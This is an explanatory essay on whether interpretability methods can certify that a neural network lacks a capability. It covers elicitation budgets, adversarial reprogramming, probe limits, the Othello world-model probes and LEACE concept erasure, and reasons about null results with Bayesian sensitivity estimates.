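# Whether interpretability can certify the absence of a capability in a neural network

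## What would it mean to certify that a network lacks a capability?

Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks, meaning the numbers they store and compute and the procedures they carry out with them. Researchers have used it many times to show that a network has some ability, usually by finding the part of the network responsible for it. It is much less clear whether interpretability could ever show that a network lacks an ability, especially a broad one such as general planning, language or coding.

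Suppose an inspector receives the weights of a network that plans routes for drones. The network has 20 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. Its developer claims that it has no general ability in language, coding or planning. The inspector can read every weight, run the network on any input and change it at will, and has to decide whether to certify the claim.

Many people would find it useful to know whether a network lacks a capability. A state that fields autonomous weapons, or inspects another state's, would want to know that a navigation system can only navigate. Advocates of narrow AI (systems built for one job, rather than general-purpose ones) need a way to show that a system is actually narrow. Developers who argue that their model cannot do serious harm are also claiming that it lacks a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a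 Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that policymakers, activists and ordinary users also need to know what models can and cannot do.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that most need an analysis of internals, on the grounds that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The survey also warns that explanations of internals are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot establish that a capability is absent.

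### What the inspector has in hand

A network of this kind is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers h and computes σ(Wh + b), where W is a matrix, b is a constant vector and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers each layer outputs for a particular input, so in the drone network they change with every map and destination. The file holds only the weights, but anyone who has them can compute the activations for any input.

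*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know a network's architecture and weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene anywhere, yet still do not understand the system. The weights file does not list the variables that would make the network intelligible, so researchers have to posit them and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

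These variables are called features. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. For example, one direction in the drone network might track the distance to the nearest no-fly zone. Looking at single neurons is a poor way to identify features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. The inspector could run the drone network on thousands of maps, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict from them whether the direct route is blocked. If the probe works on new maps, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it.

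A circuit is a set of parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues describe a common line of circuit research in which a capability is a dataset of queries, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. This definition works for comparing the circuit's score with the network's, but it is much less obvious which dataset would represent coding in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also insist that two procedures can give the same answers through different internal steps, so matching a network's outputs does not establish that a circuit works the same way.

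### What it is to have a capability

Certifying that a network lacks a capability requires first defining what it would mean to have it. Harding and Sharadin start with the ordinary word "can". To find out whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries, someone has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Similarly, to find out whether a model can do something, an evaluator chooses a set of queries and a success condition. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is the correct sum. Harding and Sharadin allow success conditions that apply to a model's internal states as well as its outputs, so their account has a place for interpretability.

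They then identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat everything around that function (the prompt, the conversion of text into tokens, the method of sampling outputs, any content filter) as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin looks at his vases.

A single query under one set of conditions is a poor test of whether a model has a capability. The model may succeed by luck. A program that emits random tokens will eventually produce any given text, but nobody would credit it with the corresponding ability. The model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, as Kevin might in a dark room. And it may succeed reliably by coincidence. If Kevin happens to have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, his perfect score is evidence only that he can recognise vases he has seen.

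Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, an output reliably succeeds at X across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at X. They call this aiming "trying" but make no claims about minds. For addition, they propose a behavioural test of whether the output changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

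A model lacks the capability to do X if no set of background conditions enables it to. A certificate of absence therefore has to cover every set of conditions, while one set is enough to show that the capability is present.

For the drone network, those conditions include every way of encoding a question as a map and every way of reading a route as an answer. The developer may object that the network plainly cannot write code because it outputs waypoints. Harding and Sharadin give this objection some support, since they hold that an action is not available to a text-only model if no string of text would count as performing it. But whether a list of waypoints counts as a program depends on the reader's conventions, and Harding and Sharadin themselves treat the conversion of outputs as external to the model. The opposite danger is crediting the network with an answer that the translator produced.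 The clause about trying is meant to exclude such cases, because the translator would then best explain the output.

Harding and Sharadin's account is hard to apply to a network like this one. Their evaluation procedure discards every output that does not come from an attempt at the task. If the drone network never attempts to code, there are no outputs left to score, and the condition goes untested. When a model attempts a task only on a narrow range of queries, a range that may be empty for the drone network, they advise caution and suggest turning to success conditions on internal states.

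Harding and Sharadin discuss two other cases that matter for what "lacking" means. In the first, a perfect filter blocks every harmful output of a model. The system of model plus filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model keeps it in masked form. In the second, further training makes a model refuse so thoroughly that no prompt ever produces an attempt. The ability seems to be gone, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem for their definition and sketch a repair, under which a capable model must have some available action that would lead to success. An inspector who cares about what later users can do with the weights may prefer to distinguish the two cases.

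### Three grades of absence

Claims that a network lacks a capability can usefully be sorted by how hard someone has tried to bring that capability out. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools and further training.

*Absence by default* means that the network does not do the task in normal use. The drone network easily meets this standard because it returns a route when given a map. A single failure is weak evidence even for this kind of absence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists reasons why a model may miss a test item despite having the ability, including unstable generation, ambiguous wording and a fault in the software that reads the answers. It recommends looking for a stable pattern across groups of similar items. But such a pattern still describes only the network's performance in normal use, and the inspector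 wants to know about its competence.

*Absence under prompting* means that no input brings the ability out while the weights stay fixed. Applying this definition requires specifying how often the model must succeed for the ability to count as present. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a given task within a computing budget. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, the task is practically impossible for the model. Above the higher one, the model solves it reliably. Success is erratic between the two, so an inspector can wrongly conclude that the ability is absent. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a test with 20 attempts will show no success 98% of the time, but a user who makes a thousand attempts and can recognise a right answer has a 63% chance of getting one.

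*Absence under further training* means that additional training, within a fixed budget, does not bring the ability out either. This grade matters most once other people hold the weights, since any of them can continue the training. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fine-tuned model is, strictly, a new model, because fine-tuning does not differ in kind from training a new model that starts from the old weights. They add that if very little compute is enough to bring an ability out, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it, and that the amount required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

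### Why the training grade needs a budget

With no limit on training, almost any sufficiently large network can acquire almost any ability, because enough training can overwrite every weight. A claim of absence is then about the network's size and layout rather than what this particular network learned. Two older results show how much ability a network can gain even when no weight changes value.

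In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched image networks with random weights for accurate subnetworks, without changing the weights. They gave each weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, switched off the rest, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent until the remaining subnetwork classified images well. A random network of 69 million weights contained a subnetwork of 20.6 million that reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test with 1,000 categories. A conventionally trained network of 21.8 million weights had the same accuracy. A random network of 25 million weights, closer in size to the drone planner, contained a subnetwork of 7.6 million that reached 68.6%.

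They explain this intuitively with a counting argument about very wide networks. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork comes close enough to a good trained network. If there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as the network widens because S grows so quickly. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found something similar for language. They obtained a working translation system by applying different masks to one random layer. With a pretrained embedding layer (which turns words into numbers), it reached 98% of the score of a small trained Transformer on one benchmark.

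It would be strange to say that a random network can already translate, because the ability comes from the search. Choosing which 30% of 25 million weights to keep takes about 22 million bits of information, which the search drew from the training data. If "having" an ability meant only that some search could find it, a file of random numbers would have the same abilities as a trained network, and the inspector's question would be meaningless.

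The other result leaves the network unchanged. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six ImageNet classifiers and put a small picture from a new task in the middle of a large image. They then optimised the surrounding frame, using the same frame for every picture, until the classifier's answers solved the new task under an arbitrary relabelling. In a task that involved counting squares, for example, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The classifiers counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy, read handwritten digits with 95 to 97.5% accuracy, and sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 59 to 69% accuracy. They also reached about 97% on digits whose pixels had been shuffled, so the effect does not depend on the new pictures looking like the old ones. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*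 (2022) describes later work that made image networks classify DNA sequences and the sentiment and topic of text.

None of these tasks is close to general coding, but they refute the argument that a network that outputs waypoints or dog breeds can therefore do nothing else. They also blur the line between prompting and training. The frame has up to 268,000 adjustable numbers, and finding good values for them takes access to the weights and a set of labelled examples. This is effectively a training run, even though the result is just an input. So a claim that a capability is absent under prompting must also specify a budget, unless the inspector limits the claim to prompts that a person might write by hand.

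An elicitation budget should state how much data, computing and human effort the claim allows for. One sensible yardstick is the amount needed to train a network from scratch. If teaching the drone network to write Python takes as much data and computing as teaching a random network of the same size, its existing weights contribute nothing to coding. If it takes a hundredth as much, the weights already contained something useful for coding, whether or not one calls it a capability.

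### Certificates, evidence and the word "general"

A certificate of absence is a checkable argument that a network lacks a named capability, with its scope and assumptions stated. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a bad step or a false assumption. Evidence is weaker, because the conclusion can be wrong even if every observation is correct.

The reprogramming experiments offer a small example of each. If a classifier is linear, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, v·x + u·p, where x is the picture, p is the frame, and v and u are the weights on each. The second term is the same for every picture, so the frame can push the answer towards one class or another but cannot change how the classifier processes the picture. Elsayed and colleagues use this to explain why their attack needs a nonlinear network. The argument is also a simple certificate, because it rules out a specific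 effect, rests on one assumption that anyone can check against the weights, and holds however long an attacker searches.

They also tried the attack on versions of the six classifiers with random weights. Five of them reached between 10 and 45% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives 10%, and the sixth reached 93%. Someone who had tested only the other five might well have concluded that networks with random weights cannot be made to read digits this way. Even those five may have failed because the search was inadequate, since the optimisation was much harder on random weights. Failures like these should lower one's confidence that the ability is within reach, but they cannot rule it out.

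The word "general" makes the developer's claim harder to state and to check. Coding covers an open-ended set of tasks, so any list the inspector draws up will leave most of them out. Harding and Sharadin argue that a benchmark can never define a capability, and that for some capabilities, such as novel scientific discovery, no benchmark fixed in advance is suitable. A certificate would have to rest on something all the tasks require, such as a mechanism or resource that the network lacks.

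The claim is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, "no general coding ability" means that the network cannot solve some large classes of programming problem. Showing this for one such class would be enough, though the inspector would still have to rule out every prompt and every training run within the budget. On a strong reading, it means that the network can do nothing that counts as coding, so the argument has to cover all programming problems. An inspector worried about a hidden general-purpose system wants something close to the strong reading, because the weak one is true of many programs that nobody would call narrow.

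Planning is the most troublesome of the three abilities because the drone network does plan. Many puzzles and scheduling problems can be represented as route problems, with each possible state as a place, each permitted move as a road, and the shortest route as the solution. If the network's method of finding routes also works on maps of this kind, its planning ability extends well beyond drones, but it may not if the method relies on regularities of real terrain. The network's behaviour on ordinary maps could be identical in both cases.

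## Why is it easier to show that a capability is present than that it is absent?

Suppose the inspector finds a circuit in the drone network that checks whether the brackets in a string of symbols match, which is a small part of reading code. If the circuit gives right answers on new strings, and the network's output goes wrong when the inspector disables it, then the network can match brackets, whatever the rest of its 20 million parameters do. If the inspector finds no such circuit, the network may still match brackets in a part the inspector did not search, or by a method the inspector could not recognise.

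One working mechanism is enough to prove that a capability is present, but proving absence requires ruling out every candidate mechanism under every set of background conditions. There are too many candidates to check one by one. A single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 subsets, and a mechanism may use directions instead of neurons or span several layers.

Positive findings still need checking. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the cue when they later explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95), and editing the activations along it affected the explanation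 more than editing along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the apparent effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed. A claim that a capability is present can fail a test like this, but it has to pass only a limited number of such tests.

### Differences that a probe merges

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes the asymmetry. It is a single-author preprint, but the relevant results are short enough to check by hand.

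Mahran starts from the fact that any observer, human or program, sorts inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. If the observer's verdict depends only on differences it can detect, it must give every member of a group the same verdict. This applies to the network under test, the test's grader, and probes.

A probe takes a reading p(φ(s)) from φ(s), a network's activations at some layer on input s. The probe *merges* two representations φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) if they differ but give the same reading. Ordinary probes merge many representations. For example, a linear probe on a layer of 1,000 neurons computes a single number w·h + c from the activations h. Adding any vector v with w·v = 0 to h leaves that number unchanged, and such vectors span 999 dimensions.

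According to Mahran's result about probes, if a probe gives two different readings, the activations it read must also differ, because its readings depend only on the activations. But two equal readings can come either from equal activations or from different ones that the probe maps to the same reading. An inspector therefore can't rule out a difference from equal readings alone.

The exception is a probe that gives different readings for any two different sets of activations the network can produce. The simplest version is to skip the probe and compare a layer's activations on two inputs number by number. If they match exactly, that layer does not distinguish the two inputs. This proves absence, but only for one pair of inputs at one layer, and the information may still reach the output through a connection that bypasses the layer. The comparison also doesn't show what the numbers mean.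 Other probes are useful because they discard everything except the property of interest, which is also why they cannot prove that a property is missing.

### A network that cannot tell two inputs apart

Mahran's theory does offer one way to prove that an ability is absent. If the network itself merges two inputs, so that everything it computes from them is the same, and no single answer is right for both, then it must get at least one of them wrong.

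Suppose a network takes a 2 × 2 image as input, with each pixel either 1 (lit) or 0 (dark), and its first layer passes on only the average of the four pixels. Listed row by row, the image (1,0,0,1) has one diagonal lit and (0,1,1,0) has the other. Both average 0.5, so the later layers receive the same input for both. If the task is to name the lit diagonal, the network gives the same answer for both images and gets one wrong. No number of extra parameters after the first layer would fix this, nor would any amount of training that leaves the first layer unchanged.

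Anyone can check this certificate against the weights. It holds only if the four first-layer weights are exactly equal and no connection bypasses the average. It also covers only some tasks. The 16 possible images have only five possible averages, and the network fails at exactly those tasks that need different answers for images with the same average. It could still count lit pixels perfectly, since the count is four times the average.

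Like any claim of absence, the certificate must also specify a budget and background conditions. If further training may change the first layer, raising the first weight from 0.25 to 0.26 would separate the diagonals, which would then give 0.51 and 0.50. Someone could also recode the input so that one diagonal arrives as four lit pixels and the other as four dark ones. The network could then answer correctly, but only because the recoding had already identified the diagonal.

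One merged pair is very little evidence that a network lacks a broad capability. A network that confuses two particular programs may still program well, just as a person who misreads one line of code may. The inspector would need to show that the network merges inputs on a large scale, in a way that affects a whole class of tasks. For example, if the drone planner ignored all input after the hundredth symbol, it could not do any task whose answer depends on later symbols.

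### Why trained networks rarely merge inputs exactly

The averaging network gives both diagonals the same output because its designer chose equal weights. With weights w₁ to w₄, the two diagonals give the same sum only if w₁ + w₄ = w₂ + w₃. The weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 give all 16 images different sums, even though the layer outputs a single number. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy the equation with probability zero.

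Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove something similar for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. They take two different prompts and treat the distance between the resulting final activations as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different activations with probability one. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the activations are the same.

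They then looked for collisions in real models by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, which took about 5 billion comparisons. No two prompts produced the same final activations in any model. With access to the activations at every position in one layer, their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small (an early and fairly small language model) without error. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a model, missing information is not the reason. If the text determines some property, a language model's activations almost certainly do too, so it is unlikely that anyone can certify absence by showing that the activations contain no information about that property.

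The drone network may be different, because the proof requires smooth activation functions and many networks use one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with such a function outputs all zeros for every input that makes all its neurons negative, so whole regions of inputs can produce the same output. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer of a transformer, but its formal argument doesn't cover these functions or training at low numerical precision. Rounding can also make different inputs produce the same output. In tests on two families of language models, von Strauss found no such collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights in 4 bits, but this doesn't round the activations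 themselves.

Near-merging seems to be more common. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a billion-parameter language model, the activations for some pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) stay almost identical through most of the layers, and that this is worst for numbers. A near-merge supports a weaker kind of certificate. Suppose two activations differ by δ, the later layers can stretch a difference by a factor of at most L, and the right outputs differ by C. If C is larger than Lδ, the network must be off by at least (C − Lδ)/2 on one of the two inputs. In the pixel network with the altered weight, δ is 0.01, so the later layers have to stretch differences a hundredfold to turn the two diagonals into outputs that differ by 1. Further training could teach them to do this, so the claim must limit how far L may grow to rule it out. Mahran leaves open whether the partition theory extends to such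 graded differences.

A lack of merging is not evidence that a network is capable. A program that returns its input unchanged distinguishes every input from every other, which, as Mahran points out, does not show competence. Similarly, a transformer's activations differ between a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign simply because the texts differ. The model may still be unable to identify the correct proof. To have an ability, a network must both make the relevant distinctions and use them correctly. In networks that keep nearly all their inputs apart, whether an ability is absent depends on the rest of the computation, which this theory proves nothing about.

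### Absence as a matter of probability

Without a proof, the inspector can still estimate how likely it is that the capability is present after a search finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability before the search is 10%. Suppose the search method detects the capability in 80% of the networks that have it (its sensitivity) and falsely reports it in 5% of the networks that do not (its false-alarm rate).

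Out of 1,000 such networks, 100 have the capability. The method finds it in 80 of them and misses it in 20. Of the 900 that lack it, the method wrongly flags 45 and clears 855. It therefore clears 875 networks in total, and 20 of those have the capability, which is 2.3%. In general, with prior probability π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

P(present, given a null result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

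On the same figures, only 80 of the 125 flagged networks (64%) have the capability, whereas all but 20 of the 875 cleared networks lack it. A null result is therefore more likely to be correct here than a positive one, but a positive one is easier to check. The inspector can try to make a flagged network use the capability, and one clear demonstration proves that it is present. No comparable experiment identifies the 20 misses among the cleared networks.

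The 2.3% also depends heavily on the inspector's initial estimate. If the inspector had put the probability that the capability was present at 50%, the same null result would have lowered it only to 17%. Lowering the probability from 10% to one in a thousand takes a sensitivity of just over 99%. The false alarm rate has little effect on this calculation, so a developer who wants to certify absence should worry mainly about what the method misses.

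Researchers can estimate sensitivity with planted cases, which are networks that they have deliberately trained to have the capability. Suppose a method finds it in ten planted cases out of ten. This sounds perfect, but a method with a sensitivity of 74% would manage ten in a row about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten out of ten therefore supports a sensitivity of only about 74%. Manufacturers face the same problem when they test samples of a product. Their formula for the number of trials without a failure, as Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives it, is

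n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence and R is the reliability they want to support. For 95% confidence in 95% reliability, n is 59. For 95% confidence in 99% sensitivity, n is 299, so the method has to find the capability in 299 planted cases without one miss. If it misses once, the requirement rises to 473.

Even 299 successes are weaker evidence than the formula implies unless the planted cases are independent draws from the population the inspector cares about. If a team uses one recipe to train the same ability into 299 copies of one network, it has tested something closer to a single case.

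Planted capabilities may also be systematically easier to detect than real ones. Researchers often plant a capability with brief extra training, which may leave a compact change in the weights, whereas a capability that forms over the whole of training may depend on many small contributions. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of mechanism that their training methods produce. If a method cannot detect the mechanism in a tenth of real cases, its true sensitivity is at most 90%, however well it does on planted cases. With a prior of 10% and the same false-alarm rate, a null result then leaves at least a 1.2% probability that the capability is present.

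Using several methods helps if they don't all make the same errors. If two methods each have a sensitivity of 80% and their errors are independent, only 4% of real cases are missed by both, and two null results lower the probability that the capability is present from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the second method makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 2.3%, where the first null result left it.

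There is good reason to expect different methods to miss the same capabilities. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all fail to reveal the difference because none of these tests detects magnetism, and only a magnet would help. Similarly, a linear probe and the ablation of single neurons may both miss an ability that the network spreads over many neurons in a nonlinear code. A researcher who got null results from both would not have much more evidence of absence than after one.

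According to Mahran, an extra observer helps exactly when it can distinguish at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing observers can tell apart. In Mahran's example, a judge who grades solutions by their final answers alone cannot tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer. Adding ten more such judges would not change that, but adding one who reads only the reasoning would. The criterion covers only which distinctions are possible, so the inspector still has to measure how often the methods fail together, by testing all of them on the same planted cases and counting joint misses. Multiplying their separate miss rates would assume that the methods fail independently, which is in doubt.

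### How to report a negative result

Two proposals from 2026 would change what researchers write when they find nothing. Eftekharizadeh's is the stricter. Researchers may claim that a network uses a variable only if a positive result beats a matched control, and a negative result supports only the verdict "not established". That verdict means that one intervention, at one place in the network and at one strength, gave no evidence on one measure. The variable might still act through another set of directions, a nonlinear code, a recoded form or components that nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh follows this rule in the study of expert cues. In three of the four models, no method produced a result that beat its control, so Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether the explanations use the cue.

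Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper that makes a causal claim about a network to state this in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. The main text should then list the identification assumptions in a numbered section. These are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed explanation from its rivals. For each core assumption, the paper should describe how to test it or what would count against it, and how the conclusions change if it fails. One of their examples bears directly on absence. When a researcher ablates some neurons and sees no effect, the usual inference assumes that the network does not distribute the ability widely, but it may.

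Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. They report the same for a further 30, but this is weak evidence that those papers lacked such a section, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. The audit of ten papers covered the main texts, but it used one coder and a hand-picked sample.

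Their proposal mainly concerns claims that some mechanism is at work, but it also applies to the drone network. An inspector who reports finding no coding ability would have to write down the assumptions behind that report, for example that such an ability would appear in the layers examined, in a form the probes can read, and that the planted cases resemble what a real developer might have produced. Joshi and colleagues would add a list of the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. After a null result, that list includes both that the network has no coding ability and that it has one the probes fail to separate from something else.

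The verdict "not established" is accurate but imprecise, because it applies equally to a single weak probe and to a method that has found 299 out of 299 planted abilities. An inspector deciding whether to sign also needs the measured sensitivity, the number and type of planted cases, and the assumed prior.

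## What does it show when a probe finds nothing?

An inspector who wants to check the drone network for coding ability might begin by probing for a small part of that ability, such as telling whether every bracket in a string has a partner. The inspector encodes several thousand strings as maps, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record 1 if the brackets match and 0 otherwise. The inspector then trains a probe on most of the records and measures its accuracy on the rest. The probe may be linear or nonlinear, and a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with a hidden layer.

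A probe accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a probe with many adjustable numbers can do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, called a control task, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. The researcher keeps the activations but gives each distinct input, such as each word, a random label that stays the same wherever the input recurs. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its own capacity may explain most of its success.

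Researchers can also compare the network with copies that have the same design but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this for BERT, an early language model. Linear probes were trained on BERT's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, probes beat the random copies only at BERT's middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. The words themselves reveal much of that information, and even random layers pass it on. So a tie with the random copies provides no evidence that training taught the layers to compute the property, although the property may still be recoverable from their activations.

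### Weak probes and strong probes

A probe's low accuracy can mean that the activations lack the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it a misuse of probing to infer from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property.

A stronger probe may find what a weaker one missed, but it may also learn the task itself. A large classifier trained on the raw strings could learn to match brackets without the drone network. If the network's activations differ for nearly all inputs, as those of language models do, the classifier can also learn to match brackets from the activations. Its success would then be weak evidence that the network itself can match brackets. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2025, in which Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to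 an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

Researchers usually prefer simple probes, to avoid finding things that are not there. Voita and Titov, for example, proposed in 2020 to score a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. But an inspector who wants to certify absence worries about missing things that are there, and a weak probe can fail for many reasons besides absence. The inspector would therefore like to see a strong probe fail. Given enough data, though, a strong probe will rarely fail on a property that the input determines, whether or not the network has any ability that uses it.

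### The Othello probes

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

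Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they had on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network but 25.4% on the random one. They concluded that if the network represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

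A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The error rate of linear probes fell from the roughly 25% they list for the old labels to 0.4% at the best layer. This was also lower than the 1.3% they list for the best nonlinear probes on the old labels, even though nonlinear probes are more powerful.

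They also checked that the network uses this representation. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of a disc by adding the corresponding direction to the activations, and counted how many of the network's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

Judging by their error rates on the old labels, the first linear probes had probably learned which tiles were occupied and very little about the colours of the discs. According to Li and colleagues, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so 47% of tiles hold a disc. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about half the discs, or 23.5% of all tiles. The linear probes had error rates close to this.

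Later work found similar results in other networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a single-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes with the relative labels recovered the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of much larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

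An inspector who had only the linear probes of 2022 might have wrongly reported that the network had no internal board. The error would have come from using black and white as labels, a natural choice because people describe the game that way. The same can happen wherever a network's variables differ from ours. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone probing for carried digits would have been looking for a variable that this method does not need.

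Even a probe trained on the right labels may miss some of what supports an ability. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. They suspect that it also has simpler rules for when the board is mostly full. If so, a probe could correctly show that the full board is missing at some layer even though the network has already computed the legal moves.

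### Four points that defeat a linear probe

A linear probe can miss a property that depends on only two activations, x and y. Suppose class A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average of each class is (0, 0). A linear probe computes a score ax + by + c, and the average score of a class is the score at its average point, which is c for both. If the probe gave positive scores to all of A and negative scores to all of B, the average scores would differ, so no linear probe separates the classes. But a probe that computes the product xy separates them perfectly, because xy is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B.

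This may be what happened in Othello. Let x be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let y be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when it is mine and black is to move, or when it is yours and white is to move. These two cases are the two points of class A, and the white discs are class B. If the network stores ownership and turn as separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but cannot combine them into the disc's colour.

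The example also shows that a null result can depend on the choice of inputs. If the inspector keeps only positions with black to move, y is always 1, and the remaining points are (1, 1) for black and (−1, 1) for white. A linear probe can then recover the colour perfectly from x, even though the network is the same.

### A theorem that does certify absence

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, generalizes the four-point example. It proves that, for a set of activations with class labels, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same average activation. A loss measures how bad a probe's predictions are, and it is convex if the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. The usual losses for training probes are convex.

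If every class has the same average activation, a linear probe trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant guess. By convexity, the probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class's average activation. This prediction is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well as using the probe.

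On the four points, the standard logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a point in A with score s and log(1 + e^s) for a point in B. The loss of any linear probe is then at least

½ [log(1 + e^(−c)) + log(1 + e^c)] ≥ log 2,

and log 2 is the loss of a probe that always gives both classes a probability of one half.

Conversely, if the averages differ, giving the probe a small weight along their difference lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

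The result is a full certificate of absence. Anyone can check it by comparing the class averages, without training a probe or worrying about whether the training went well. The theorem also gives a way to remove a concept. The LEACE method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Among linear erasers (those that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant), LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

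However, it covers only one labelled concept, linear readers, one distribution of data and convex losses. It does not cover plain accuracy, which is not a convex loss. On the four points, the rule "class A if x + y is greater than 1" is right about three, even though the averages are equal.

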